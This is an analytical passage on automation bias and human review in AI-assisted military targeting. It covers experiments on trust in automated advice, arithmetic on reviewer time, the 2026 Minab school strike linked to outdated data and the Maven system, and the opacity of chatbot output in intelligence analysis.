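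That combines two properties, since a system can be steady without being accurate. An early experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, separated them. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults had to steer, manage the fuel and watch four gauges at the same time, while software also monitored the gauges. In every ten-minute period, 16 faults appeared on the gauges. The software fixed most of them, and the participants had to spot the rest.

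For some participants the software always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and for others it always caught nine (56.25%). For a third group it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. This third group soon noticed more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. Participants whose software had a constant rate noticed far fewer, with no significant difference between the high and low rates. Consistent software made its users inattentive even when it missed nearly half the faults.

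The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people form an early impression of a device and stop questioning it if nothing changes. Users of the changing software never settled into such an impression. When the software stopped working for the last 20 minutes, people used to steady performance became more alert but still did not catch up with the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported a fuller version of the experiment, with 40 people. The gap between software with constant reliability and software with changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, the gap disappeared and they caught failures very well with either kind of software. An operator's other duties therefore matter as much as their attitude to AI. Someone who watches Maven while also answering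 the radio and writing reports is at greater risk of missing its errors than someone who only watches Maven.

The experiment measured errors of omission, so it complements the West Point study, which measured errors of commission, but can't confirm it.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports a more recent experiment, which tested whether the accuracy of software affects how often people reject its wrong advice. For each of 120 missions, 193 people, mostly students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles after software recommended one. The recommendation was correct in 65% of missions for half the participants and in 90% for the others, and they received feedback after every choice. Participants trusted the more accurate software more and decided faster with it, but overall the two groups did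 not differ significantly in how often they rejected a wrong recommendation.

People whose screens gave the most detail about how the software had reached its scores rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable software and 65% of those from the more reliable software. With a less detailed screen, the software's accuracy made no clear difference. Together with the older result, this is mixed evidence that accuracy itself causes over-reliance. The evidence is stronger that people stop checking a system that always behaves the same way, especially when they are busy.

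Checking an accurate system less often can also be reasonable, and Gegoff and colleagues note that some theorists consider it a sensible way to divide limited attention. Suppose one system gives 30 wrong recommendations in every 100 and its users catch 76% of them, while a better system gives 10 and its users catch 65%. About seven errors get through with the worse system and between three and four with the better one, even though the better system's users are less watchful. A commander should worry if the system becomes less accurate and its users keep checking at the old rate.

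Users can also pick up a system's biases without noticing. In a mine-detection experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people worked with an automated target recognition system that raised either many false alarms or few, though the chance of a mine was the same. People who did not know the false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the system raised many false alarms, while those who knew it hardly changed. Similarly, a drone analyst whose software often marks tankers as launchers could start to see launchers more readily. Telling the analyst how often the software is wrong may help prevent this.

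## Whether soldiers trust AI advice to strike, and what explanations change

The person who approves a strike usually gets the target's identification from someone else, or from software, and must judge whether the evidence and the expected civilian harm allow an attack. *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) tested this decision on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who will answer for its mistakes.

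### The Israeli experiments

The researchers built a replica that closely copied the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for targeting. In two experiments, participants considered simulated strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human intelligence officers. The researchers also varied the expected harm to civilians.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, and the difference was especially clear when many civilians were likely to be harmed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars often repeat the claim that people rubber-stamp AI advice, and that through this repetition it risks becoming conventional wisdom without being tested. He also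 warns that his own result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence against the idea that officers defer to software because it is software. It comes from members of the armed force whose use of AI started much of the debate, and they tended to trust people more. But it compares trust in AI with trust in people, not with the AI's accuracy, so officers who prefer human advice may still approve the AI's recommendations too readily. Suppose officers approve 95 of every 100 recommendations from human colleagues and 90 of every 100 from software, and only 70 in each set are sound. They favour people, yet they still approve at least 20 unsound strikes on the software's advice.

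The researchers call the preference algorithm aversion, but the name fits only if intelligence from the AI was as good as intelligence from the officers. Participants could reasonably doubt that, because people can ask a colleague how they know something and may know how often that colleague has been wrong. It also makes sense to demand better evidence as the likely civilian toll rises, because a wrongful strike would do more harm. Demanding it only from the AI is harder to justify, unless people think its mistakes are harder to spot.

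Some factors unrelated to the intelligence influenced approvals. A reader of the paper listed several in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. People's certainty about their decisions varied with their technological knowledge.

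### What changed when participants saw the source data

Explainable AI shows a user the data or reasons behind a recommendation. By Shereshevsky's account, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario, which weakened the preference for human officers. The paper's abstract says that explainable features reduce the aversion to AI and lead to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations, while Shereshevsky writes that more detail "eliminated" the gap. Both descriptions could fit the same data, since a gap can become too small to detect statistically without reaching zero.

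If only the second experiment showed source data, the evidence for the data's effect comes from comparing two experiments. This is weaker evidence than randomly assigning people within one experiment to see the data or not would give, because participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

The change probably occurred because participants could assume that a human officer had grounds for a recommendation and would explain them if asked, but they had no such assurance about the software until it showed its data. If they had just disliked machines, three pieces of data should have made less difference. If this is right, much of what looks like aversion to AI is a reasonable response to missing information.

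A smaller gap between approval of human and AI advice does not prove that decisions have improved. Suppose two groups of officers consider the same 100 recommendations to strike, of which 75 are sound. One group thinks they come from human colleagues and approves 70. The other thinks they come from AI and approves 50, of which 45 are sound. The second group then sees the source data and also approves 70, so the gap disappears. If the 20 additional approvals are all sound, the data helped officers recognise good advice. But if 15 of them are unsound, the data mostly made bad advice more convincing. The gap could also close because officers came to doubt their human colleagues more. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know which recommendations were sound and count approvals of sound and unsound ones separately.

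Even a strike on a correctly identified militant may be unlawful because of the expected harm to civilians. If officers had been refusing disproportionate strikes because they distrusted AI, an explanation that removed their distrust would have led to civilian deaths, even though all the information on the screen was true.

The source data shown to a user is also only a selection. In the earlier example of the disused community centre, it could include the visits by unmarked trucks but not the food deliveries. Another commenter on Schneier's post, who described having worked with intelligence analysts, asked how a user who sees some of the inputs can know whether the system has withheld others. Three supporting facts may persuade a user more than a bare score would, without helping the user test the conclusion any better.

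The kind of explanation probably matters a lot. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that the designs that best reduce automation bias make users think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen that shows the strongest evidence against a recommendation, or asks the officer to open the original video before approving, would fit these findings better than one that lists three reasons to agree.

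### What American officers say earns their trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) of the US Army War College examined a wider set of features. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which many future US generals and admirals attend. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a product at random and estimates how much each one affects people's ratings.

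Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army used in a large war. The descriptions differed in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people had over it, who regulated it, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The number of civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. The highest toll lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a toll of two or fewer, to an average of 0.47. Precision had a smaller effect, with average trust of 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least. Officers trusted shared control between people and machine (0.68) more than full autonomy (0.59), but they also gave lower ratings to systems that people operated entirely by hand. They rated technology higher when it was for collecting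 intelligence rather than for strikes, and when it was under American or international regulation rather than none. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had also adopted it.

In these answers, officers weighed benefits and harms instead of accepting or rejecting AI outright. When more than about 20 civilians died, trust fell regardless of how much the technology contributed to the mission. But one officer expressed algorithm aversion, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

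Civilian deaths affected trust most, but an officer in a real war cannot know their number before approving a strike. Lushenko's descriptions stated how many civilians had died, whereas a commander has only an estimate, which may rest partly on data from the same software. Users can know a system's precision and testing beforehand, but precision affected trust only about a third as much as civilian deaths did. Armed forces that want trust to follow accuracy may therefore have to present error rates in a form that users will take as seriously as a casualty figure.

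The study also provides little evidence of what officers would do. They rated a technology, which in some versions acted without human control, and never had to accept or reject a particular piece of advice. The descriptions concerned technology used by forces already at war, although the article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

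The sample was small, and Lushenko did not choose it to represent the armed forces. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer gave several ratings, so the survey produced over 800, but they came from about 100 people.

That account also compares the senior officers with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Junior officers are more likely than senior ones to work directly with a system's output, so the senior officers' caution may be a poor guide to how users will behave.

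### What Australian cadets did

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recorded people's choices instead of asking for their opinions. In 2024 they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which an unknown person approached or walked past a colleague. They could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after hostile intent had been positively identified.

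The person had a rifle or a gun in some clips and a camera or a phone in others. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and the rest had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a program that draws boxes around objects in a video and names them.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it, which these cadets seem not to have done.

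The cadets could have used help with the first set of clips. Read as an ordinary logistic model, the published coefficients imply that with sharp footage in that set, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, which means they shot most of the people holding cameras. A correct label should have helped most in those camera clips. In the second set, the coefficients imply that the cadets were right about 95% of the time, so labels could have improved their decisions only slightly.

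This does not prove that soldiers ignore AI. The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them altogether. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. In the sharper clips of the first set, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have shifted an otherwise fifty-fifty decision by about ten percentage points in either direction. The labels also only described objects, and nothing on the screen advised the cadets to shoot.

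The cadets could also see the person for themselves, which may be why the labels had so little effect. Participants in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues had to rely on memory, and they usually deferred to the robot when it disagreed, especially if they considered it intelligent. However, the cadets' mistakes over the cameras show that people can also be wrong about what they see.

### Why reports from the field look different

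None of this resembles the reports that Israeli officers approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each. But accounts of Israeli targeting differ. Tal Mimran, a specialist in law and military technology, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations where a team of experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of attacking a target that a system had located. He was discussing Gospel, not Lavender, so both accounts may be accurate for different systems, targets or stages of the war.

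In the experiments, researchers told participants whether intelligence came from AI or from people, and the whole effect depended on that label. In the war, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not say whether intelligence came from human analysts or from AI, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Generals who distrust AI can act on that distrust only if they know that AI produced the target.

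The conditions in which people decide also differ. The studies above were not designed to compare these conditions, so what follows is mostly reasoning from how the studies were set up.

**Time pressure**, the most obvious explanation, cannot be the whole one. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, as long as the reported Lavender reviews, yet the cadets did not follow the labels. West Point cadets also resisted most wrong advice after looking at an aircraft for ten seconds or less. But in both cases the cadets had the evidence in front of them, while an officer who has only a name and a score would need 20 seconds just to open the file. Haste also pushes people towards whatever takes least effort, which may be approval in a targeting cell but could just as well be refusal in an experiment.

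**Repetition** could wear down an officer's initial doubts. Twelve clips are few enough to still feel new, but by the four-hundredth name of the week the work is routine, and most of the earlier names will have seemed fine. The closest evidence comes from *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser on tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

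At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. After three months, the cadets gave the robot's advice about as much weight as a person's, and they showed no sign of the preference for humans found among the Israeli participants.

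Familiarity may have removed such a preference, but the study cannot show this, because nobody measured the robot's influence at the start. All the cadets received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. The question was also about values and had no correct answer, so an adviser could not get it wrong.

**Real consequences** could make officers approve more strikes or fewer. Refusing a strike in a simulation has no consequences, so a participant can easily hold to high standards, whereas an officer in a war may believe that a man left alive will kill members of a neighbouring unit tomorrow. The link between vengefulness and approval in the Israeli experiments suggests that anger after an attack such as that of 7 October could raise approvals further. But knowing that real children may die could make an officer much more careful than any simulation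 does.

Orders from superiors most likely explain what happened in Gaza, since the army had loosened its rule for confirming Lavender's predictions. Participants in the Israeli experiments gave their own judgement, whereas an officer in a targeting cell applies a rule. An opinion article in War on the Rocks argues that militaries under operational pressure increasingly treat human judgement as a bottleneck to remove. If so, an officer might share all the participants' doubts and still approve the name.

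**Awareness of being studied** probably made participants more careful, an objection that a reader of Schneier's blog raised to the Israeli result. Both groups knew they were being studied, so their caution should have lowered approvals in both. The objection therefore applies more to the overall level of approvals than to the gap between AI and human sources. Being studied could create a gap only if participants guessed that the study was about AI and tried to look sceptical of it, which some Israeli personnel may well have done after the publicity about Lavender.

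### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A useful test would put trained officers through a multi-day targeting exercise, with a replica like the Israeli one and recommendations whose accuracy the researchers knew in advance. The researchers would assign conditions at random and count approvals of right and wrong recommendations separately.

| Explanation | What the researchers would change | Result that would support it |
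|---|---|---|
| **Time pressure** | Allow 20 seconds or ten minutes for each recommendation | More wrong approvals at 20 seconds, even under a strict rule |
| **Repetition** | Nothing; they would follow the same officers from the first day to the last | Wrong approvals rise over the days while time and rules stay the same |
| **Orders from above** | Let officers rely on the recommendation, or require a second source | More wrong approvals under the looser rule, even with ten minutes |
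| **Awareness of being studied** | Tell some officers that researchers will examine each decision, and others only that the exercise keeps records | More wrong approvals in the second group |

Testing time, rules and observation at two levels each gives eight combinations. Labelling half the recommendations as the work of human officers would show whether any effect is specific to AI. If haste leads to just as many wrong approvals of recommendations labelled as human, everyone who approves strikes needs more time, whatever the source of the advice.

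Before each decision, the officers should also privately record how likely they think the target is to be valid. This would distinguish officers who believe the advice from those who only comply with it. An officer who approves a strike after writing down 90% trusts the advice, perhaps too much, but one who approves after writing down 40% is following a rule or giving in to pressure, and a course on automation bias would do little to change that.

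Real consequences are the hardest condition to reproduce. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* describes one way to create them on a small scale. Participants either chose freely whether to give another person a painful electric shock or followed an order from an experimenter, who was sometimes a military officer and sometimes a civilian. A targeting exercise could similarly penalize another participant for each wrong approval, for example by taking away money, but the penalty would be far less serious than a death. To study decisions that kill people, armed forces would have to examine their own records, for example by comparing how often officers rejected recommendations before and after a change in the rules for approving them.

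## What speed and volume leave of human review

An officer may have 20 seconds or ten minutes to check a target, depending on how many targets arrive and how many people check them. Suppose a force must check 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Twenty reviewers working the whole day without a break would have 480 staff-hours between them, or about 29 minutes per target. A staff of 2,000 would have 48 staff-hours per target. The 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people, and the Iraq cell it matched in exercises had roughly 2,000. Cutting the staff that much removes about 99% of the time available for checking, unless the software does some of the checking itself.

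In practice reviewers have to sleep, and a careful force wants more than one person to look at each target.

| Illustrative time per target (1,000 targets in 24 hours) | 20 reviewers | 2,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone works without a break** | 29 minutes | 48 hours |
| **Everyone works a 12-hour shift** | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| **12-hour shifts, and two people check each target separately** | 7 minutes each | 12 hours each |

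A single commander who approved all 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, however large the staff. A force can let more officers approve strikes, but then less senior people make the decisions.

### What a reviewer has to check

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of AI in verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For a building, this means checking whether the law allows attacks on this kind of place, whether the building in the file is that kind of place, and whether the file still describes what stands at those coordinates. An enemy naval base easily passes the legal test, but a reviewer who gets that right can still approve a strike on a building that stopped being part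 of the base years ago.

Suppose reading the file takes 5 minutes, comparing new satellite images with old ones takes 10, searching maps and public sources takes 10, and estimating the harm to civilians takes 20. At 45 minutes each, 1,000 targets need 750 staff-hours, or one 12-hour shift for 63 people. That is three times as many people as in the small cell but far fewer than 2,000, so on these assumptions a force could keep most of the reduction in staff and still check every target.

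Preparing targets in advance also changes how much time reviewers have for each one. If staff had completed the files on 900 of the 1,000 targets before the war, and needed only 10 minutes on the day to check each one for changes, those checks would take 150 hours. The 20 reviewers, working without rest, would have 330 hours left for the 100 new targets, or more than three hours for each.

However, a prepared file gets less reliable with age. Updating 5,000 files twice a year, at an hour each time, takes 10,000 staff-hours, about the work of six full-time people. If nobody does this, the recheck on the day is the last chance to catch a change, and a busy reviewer has little reason to look hard at a tidy old file.

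### The first month in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command alone had hit 5,500 by 11 March, and an Israeli official gave a separate figure of 3,400 for Israel. The monthly total averages about 430 targets a day, which would give the 20 reviewers a little over an hour for each, though they would probably have fewer old files to draw on as the weeks went by.

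Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes large amounts of intelligence on each target, some of it several years old, and says staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the attack. Staff therefore had new files to check and old ones to update at the same time.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the Israeli military was also using Maven. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The military has not said how many of the targets Maven proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

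Steven Feldstein, who testified at the September hearing in Congress, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target. He was describing a general problem and did not give a measured time. Sources told Axios that by July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war continued, and Feldstein thinks leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

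Either the enemy or one's own side can impose a short deadline. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) contrasts nuclear early warning, where a missile may land within half an hour, with reports from Gaza that superiors pressed staff to keep up with the software. By these accounts, the army largely caused its reviewers' lack of time. An Israeli source said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that the army judged its targeting staff by how many targets they produced.

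Iran's mobile launchers put the Americans under time pressure because a launcher can move or fire. Speed also has some military value against buildings, since attackers may want to hit a base before its personnel leave. But a building can't move, so an hour's delay to check a doubtful one would rarely lose the target.

Amoroso and colleagues also point out that checking an AI's output takes time, which may cancel the time the AI saves. Suppose staff used to spend four hours preparing a target and one hour checking it, and software cuts the preparation to five minutes. The job then takes 65 minutes instead of 300, which is 4.6 times as fast. Because so little preparation time is left to cut, almost any further gain in speed has to come from shortening the check. A force that wants to work ten times as fast as it originally did has only 30 minutes per target, so it must cut the check from 60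 minutes to 25.

### What happened in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade earlier.

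Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and teachers in Minab started calling parents to collect their children. A teacher who survived said the first missile struck at about 11:16, and a second less than a minute later. Some staff moved children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area. Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles, while an Iranian official and the Los Angeles Times reported three.

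Airwars identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and recorded at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a death toll of 168, which the Minab prosecutor later reduced to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Some reports put the toll as high as 175. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many reports called it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

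The physical evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the compound, and neither Israel nor Iran is known to have Tomahawks. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so the school was one of several buildings hit. The school had been online for years, and anyone with an internet connection could have found out what the building was.

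The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in June he said, "I don't think it was us". Cooper has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its findings until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released them by late November. By contrast, it admitted its mistake and gave details less than a month after the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

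### What officials say went wrong

Nearly everything known about the American side comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, based on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, but its headline goes further than the findings, which include reliance on AI as one of several failures.

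According to these officials, American databases still listed the whole compound as a military site. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the people developing targets never learned of it. The two accounts agree, but they may come from the same source.

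The second failure was a shortage of staff. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon reportedly cut the number of people working to reduce civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. If that team had to screen 1,000 targets in a day, ten people working nonstop would have about 14 minutes for each target, and one person would have about 86 seconds.

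Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts to the centre had stopped it from updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. But he also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's correction went astray years before the cuts. The cuts therefore removed a chance to catch an old mistake but did not create it.

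The third failure was haste combined with reliance on Maven. The order for a large assault came in the last days of February, and staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag anything about the school.

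If this account is right, the strike involved both kinds of error that automation bias can produce. Staff accepted a bad recommendation and took the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was sound. Palantir's reply makes the second error look worse. The company told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Some users thus believed that Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, which Palantir did not consider the software's job.

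Early reports also blamed Anthropic's language model Claude, because the Pentagon had connected it to Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, and that the available analyses point to outdated data and the targeting process.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His belief is consistent with the Pentagon's position that commanders decide on every strike. So a human probably approved the strike at Minab, and that approval did not prevent the school from being hit.

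Extra time might not have saved it either. Even in 29 minutes, a reviewer who opened a recent satellite image could have seen the playground. But a reviewer short of time has to choose which files to examine closely, and the Minab compound had been listed for years as a Revolutionary Guard base, so it probably seemed to need little checking. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI that simply copies existing military work can speed up such errors.

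Supporters of AI can fairly say that an outdated database could have led to the same strike without Maven, but critics can answer that a slower campaign would have given staff more chances to notice the error. The Pentagon's review may contain relevant evidence, such as how long the file was open and who looked at it, but outsiders cannot assess that evidence until the Pentagon publishes it.

### The UN mission's findings

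A fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported on the strike in September. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This rules out a stray missile or damage from a hit on the base next door, so the mistake was in the choice of target, a kind of mistake that review is meant to catch.

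The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its report calls the American conduct reckless and describes the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). In the mission's view, the Americans aimed at the building without verifying thoroughly enough to learn that it was a school. The finding did not depend on anyone knowing that children were inside.

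The experts reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out that strike. The experts' report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, but they mainly attacked the Human Rights Council and did not offer a different account of what happened at the school. Who should be held responsible for such a strike is a separate question from how the review failed.

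### Using AI to recheck the intelligence

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

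These changes address the failures that officials described, and AI suits part of the job well because a program can compare thousands of old files with new images without getting tired. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely get features for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. In this case, it seems that either Central Command asked for them or Palantir offered them.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are out of date, and reviewers working alone would catch 5 of them. The software flags 8 of the 10, along with 50 files that are current. With 480 staff-hours, the reviewers can spend four hours on each of the 58 flagged files and still have about 15 minutes for each of the others, which is a large improvement over working alone. If they check only the flagged files, they miss 2 outdated ones instead of 5. But if the software flags only 4 of the 10, reviewers who check only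 the flagged files miss 6, one more than they would without it.

The result therefore depends on how often the software catches a stale file and on whether its users know that rate, which nobody has published. Staff who assumed before Minab that Maven would warn them now have more reason to think so, which could make them less watchful even as the tool improves.

The added public information probably matters more than the added AI. A program that checked only the old database for contradictions might have found none at Minab, because the database consistently listed a military site. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the school's website or a recent photograph.

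Maven cannot correct the military's master databases, so a person still has to transfer corrections from one system to the other, as in 2019. If nobody does, the warning can get lost, as the analyst's did, and the next planners will start from the same wrong entry.

### When every target is lawful

A much larger supply of targets can weaken restraint even if reviewers check each one carefully and every strike is lawful, according to Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Israeli legal scholar Shereshevsky, whose team found officers more cautious about AI than about human sources. The discussion so far has assumed instead that the danger lies in approving the wrong targets.

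As Shereshevsky explains in Feldstein's Carnegie publication, the law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but requires none. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone for moral, practical or operational reasons. One practical reason was the work needed to find and prepare each target. A force that could prepare 50 targets a year had to decide which ones mattered most. A force that can prepare 100 a day can attack nearly everything the law allows, and may never consider what to leave alone.

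The rule of proportionality does not fill this gap, because commanders apply it to each attack separately. Suppose a force has 400 lawful targets. Attacks on the 20 most valuable are expected to kill two civilians each, and attacks on the other 380 are expected to kill one civilian for every two strikes. If staff can prepare only the first 20 attacks, the expected toll is 40 civilian deaths. If software prepares all 400, it is 230. The commanders accept less harm for the less valuable targets, as the rule requires, yet the expected toll is nearly six times as high. No reviewer made a mistake, so better review would not have prevented the increase.

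Shereshevsky presents this as theory and does not claim empirical proof. In Somalia, too, more strikes accounted for most of the additional deaths, but Washington had loosened its rules at the same time. The Iran campaign partly fits the argument. American and Israeli forces struck hundreds of targets a day in the first month, and by July the Americans had reportedly used up most of their target list. But running short of targets also suggests that the software could not keep supplying worthwhile ones indefinitely, or that someone was still rejecting poor ones.

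One objection is that commanders still choose the tempo. Commanders, not Maven, ordered an assault on 1,000 targets in a day, and a commander with a list of 400 targets can strike only 20. The pressure that Amoroso and colleagues describe in Gaza also came from superiors who wanted more targets.

The reply is right about who decides, but it understates how a new ability changes what people ask for. When targets took weeks to prepare, a commander who struck 20 did not have to justify leaving out the other 380. Once all 400 are on the screen, that commander may have to explain to a president or a defence secretary why the force is not striking the rest. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that restraint used to be partly automatic and now requires a decision.

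A commander could make that decision by first setting how long each review should take, then limiting strikes to the number of targets that can be reviewed. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts and spending an hour on each target could review 240 a day, so 1,000 targets would have taken them just over four days. Some launchers would have escaped by then, so a commander might exempt launchers and apply the limit only to buildings, such as those in the compound at Minab.

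## How chatbots change intelligence analysis and staff work

A reviewer who doubts a building on Maven's map can open a recent satellite image of it. A chatbot's answer is harder to check, because it is text and the evidence behind it may be anywhere. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare* contrasts them with earlier military AI, which developers trained for one task on data chosen for that task. Armed forces now build language models into decision-support systems that draw on satellite images, social media and intercepted communications at once.

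### What a written answer hides

When Maven draws a box around a truck, the box means only that something at that spot looks like a launcher. An analyst can look at the same video and disagree. A language model asked about a ship might return three paragraphs that combine a shipping database, a news story, an intercepted call and a guess, all in the same tone. Unless the system links each sentence to a source, the reader can't tell where each part came from or whether some of it was made up. Even a link to a real document can mislead if the document doesn't support the sentence.

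Fluent writing can also hide how weak a conclusion is. Suppose a model writes, without qualification, that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear programme. The claim depends on three guesses: that the vacuum pumps on board are a type used to enrich uranium (80% likely), that the buyer is a front company (70% likely if the first guess is right), and that the company works for the nuclear programme and not for a refinery (60% likely if the first two are right). Together, these make the claim about 34% likely, so a careful analyst would write that it is possible but probably wrong.

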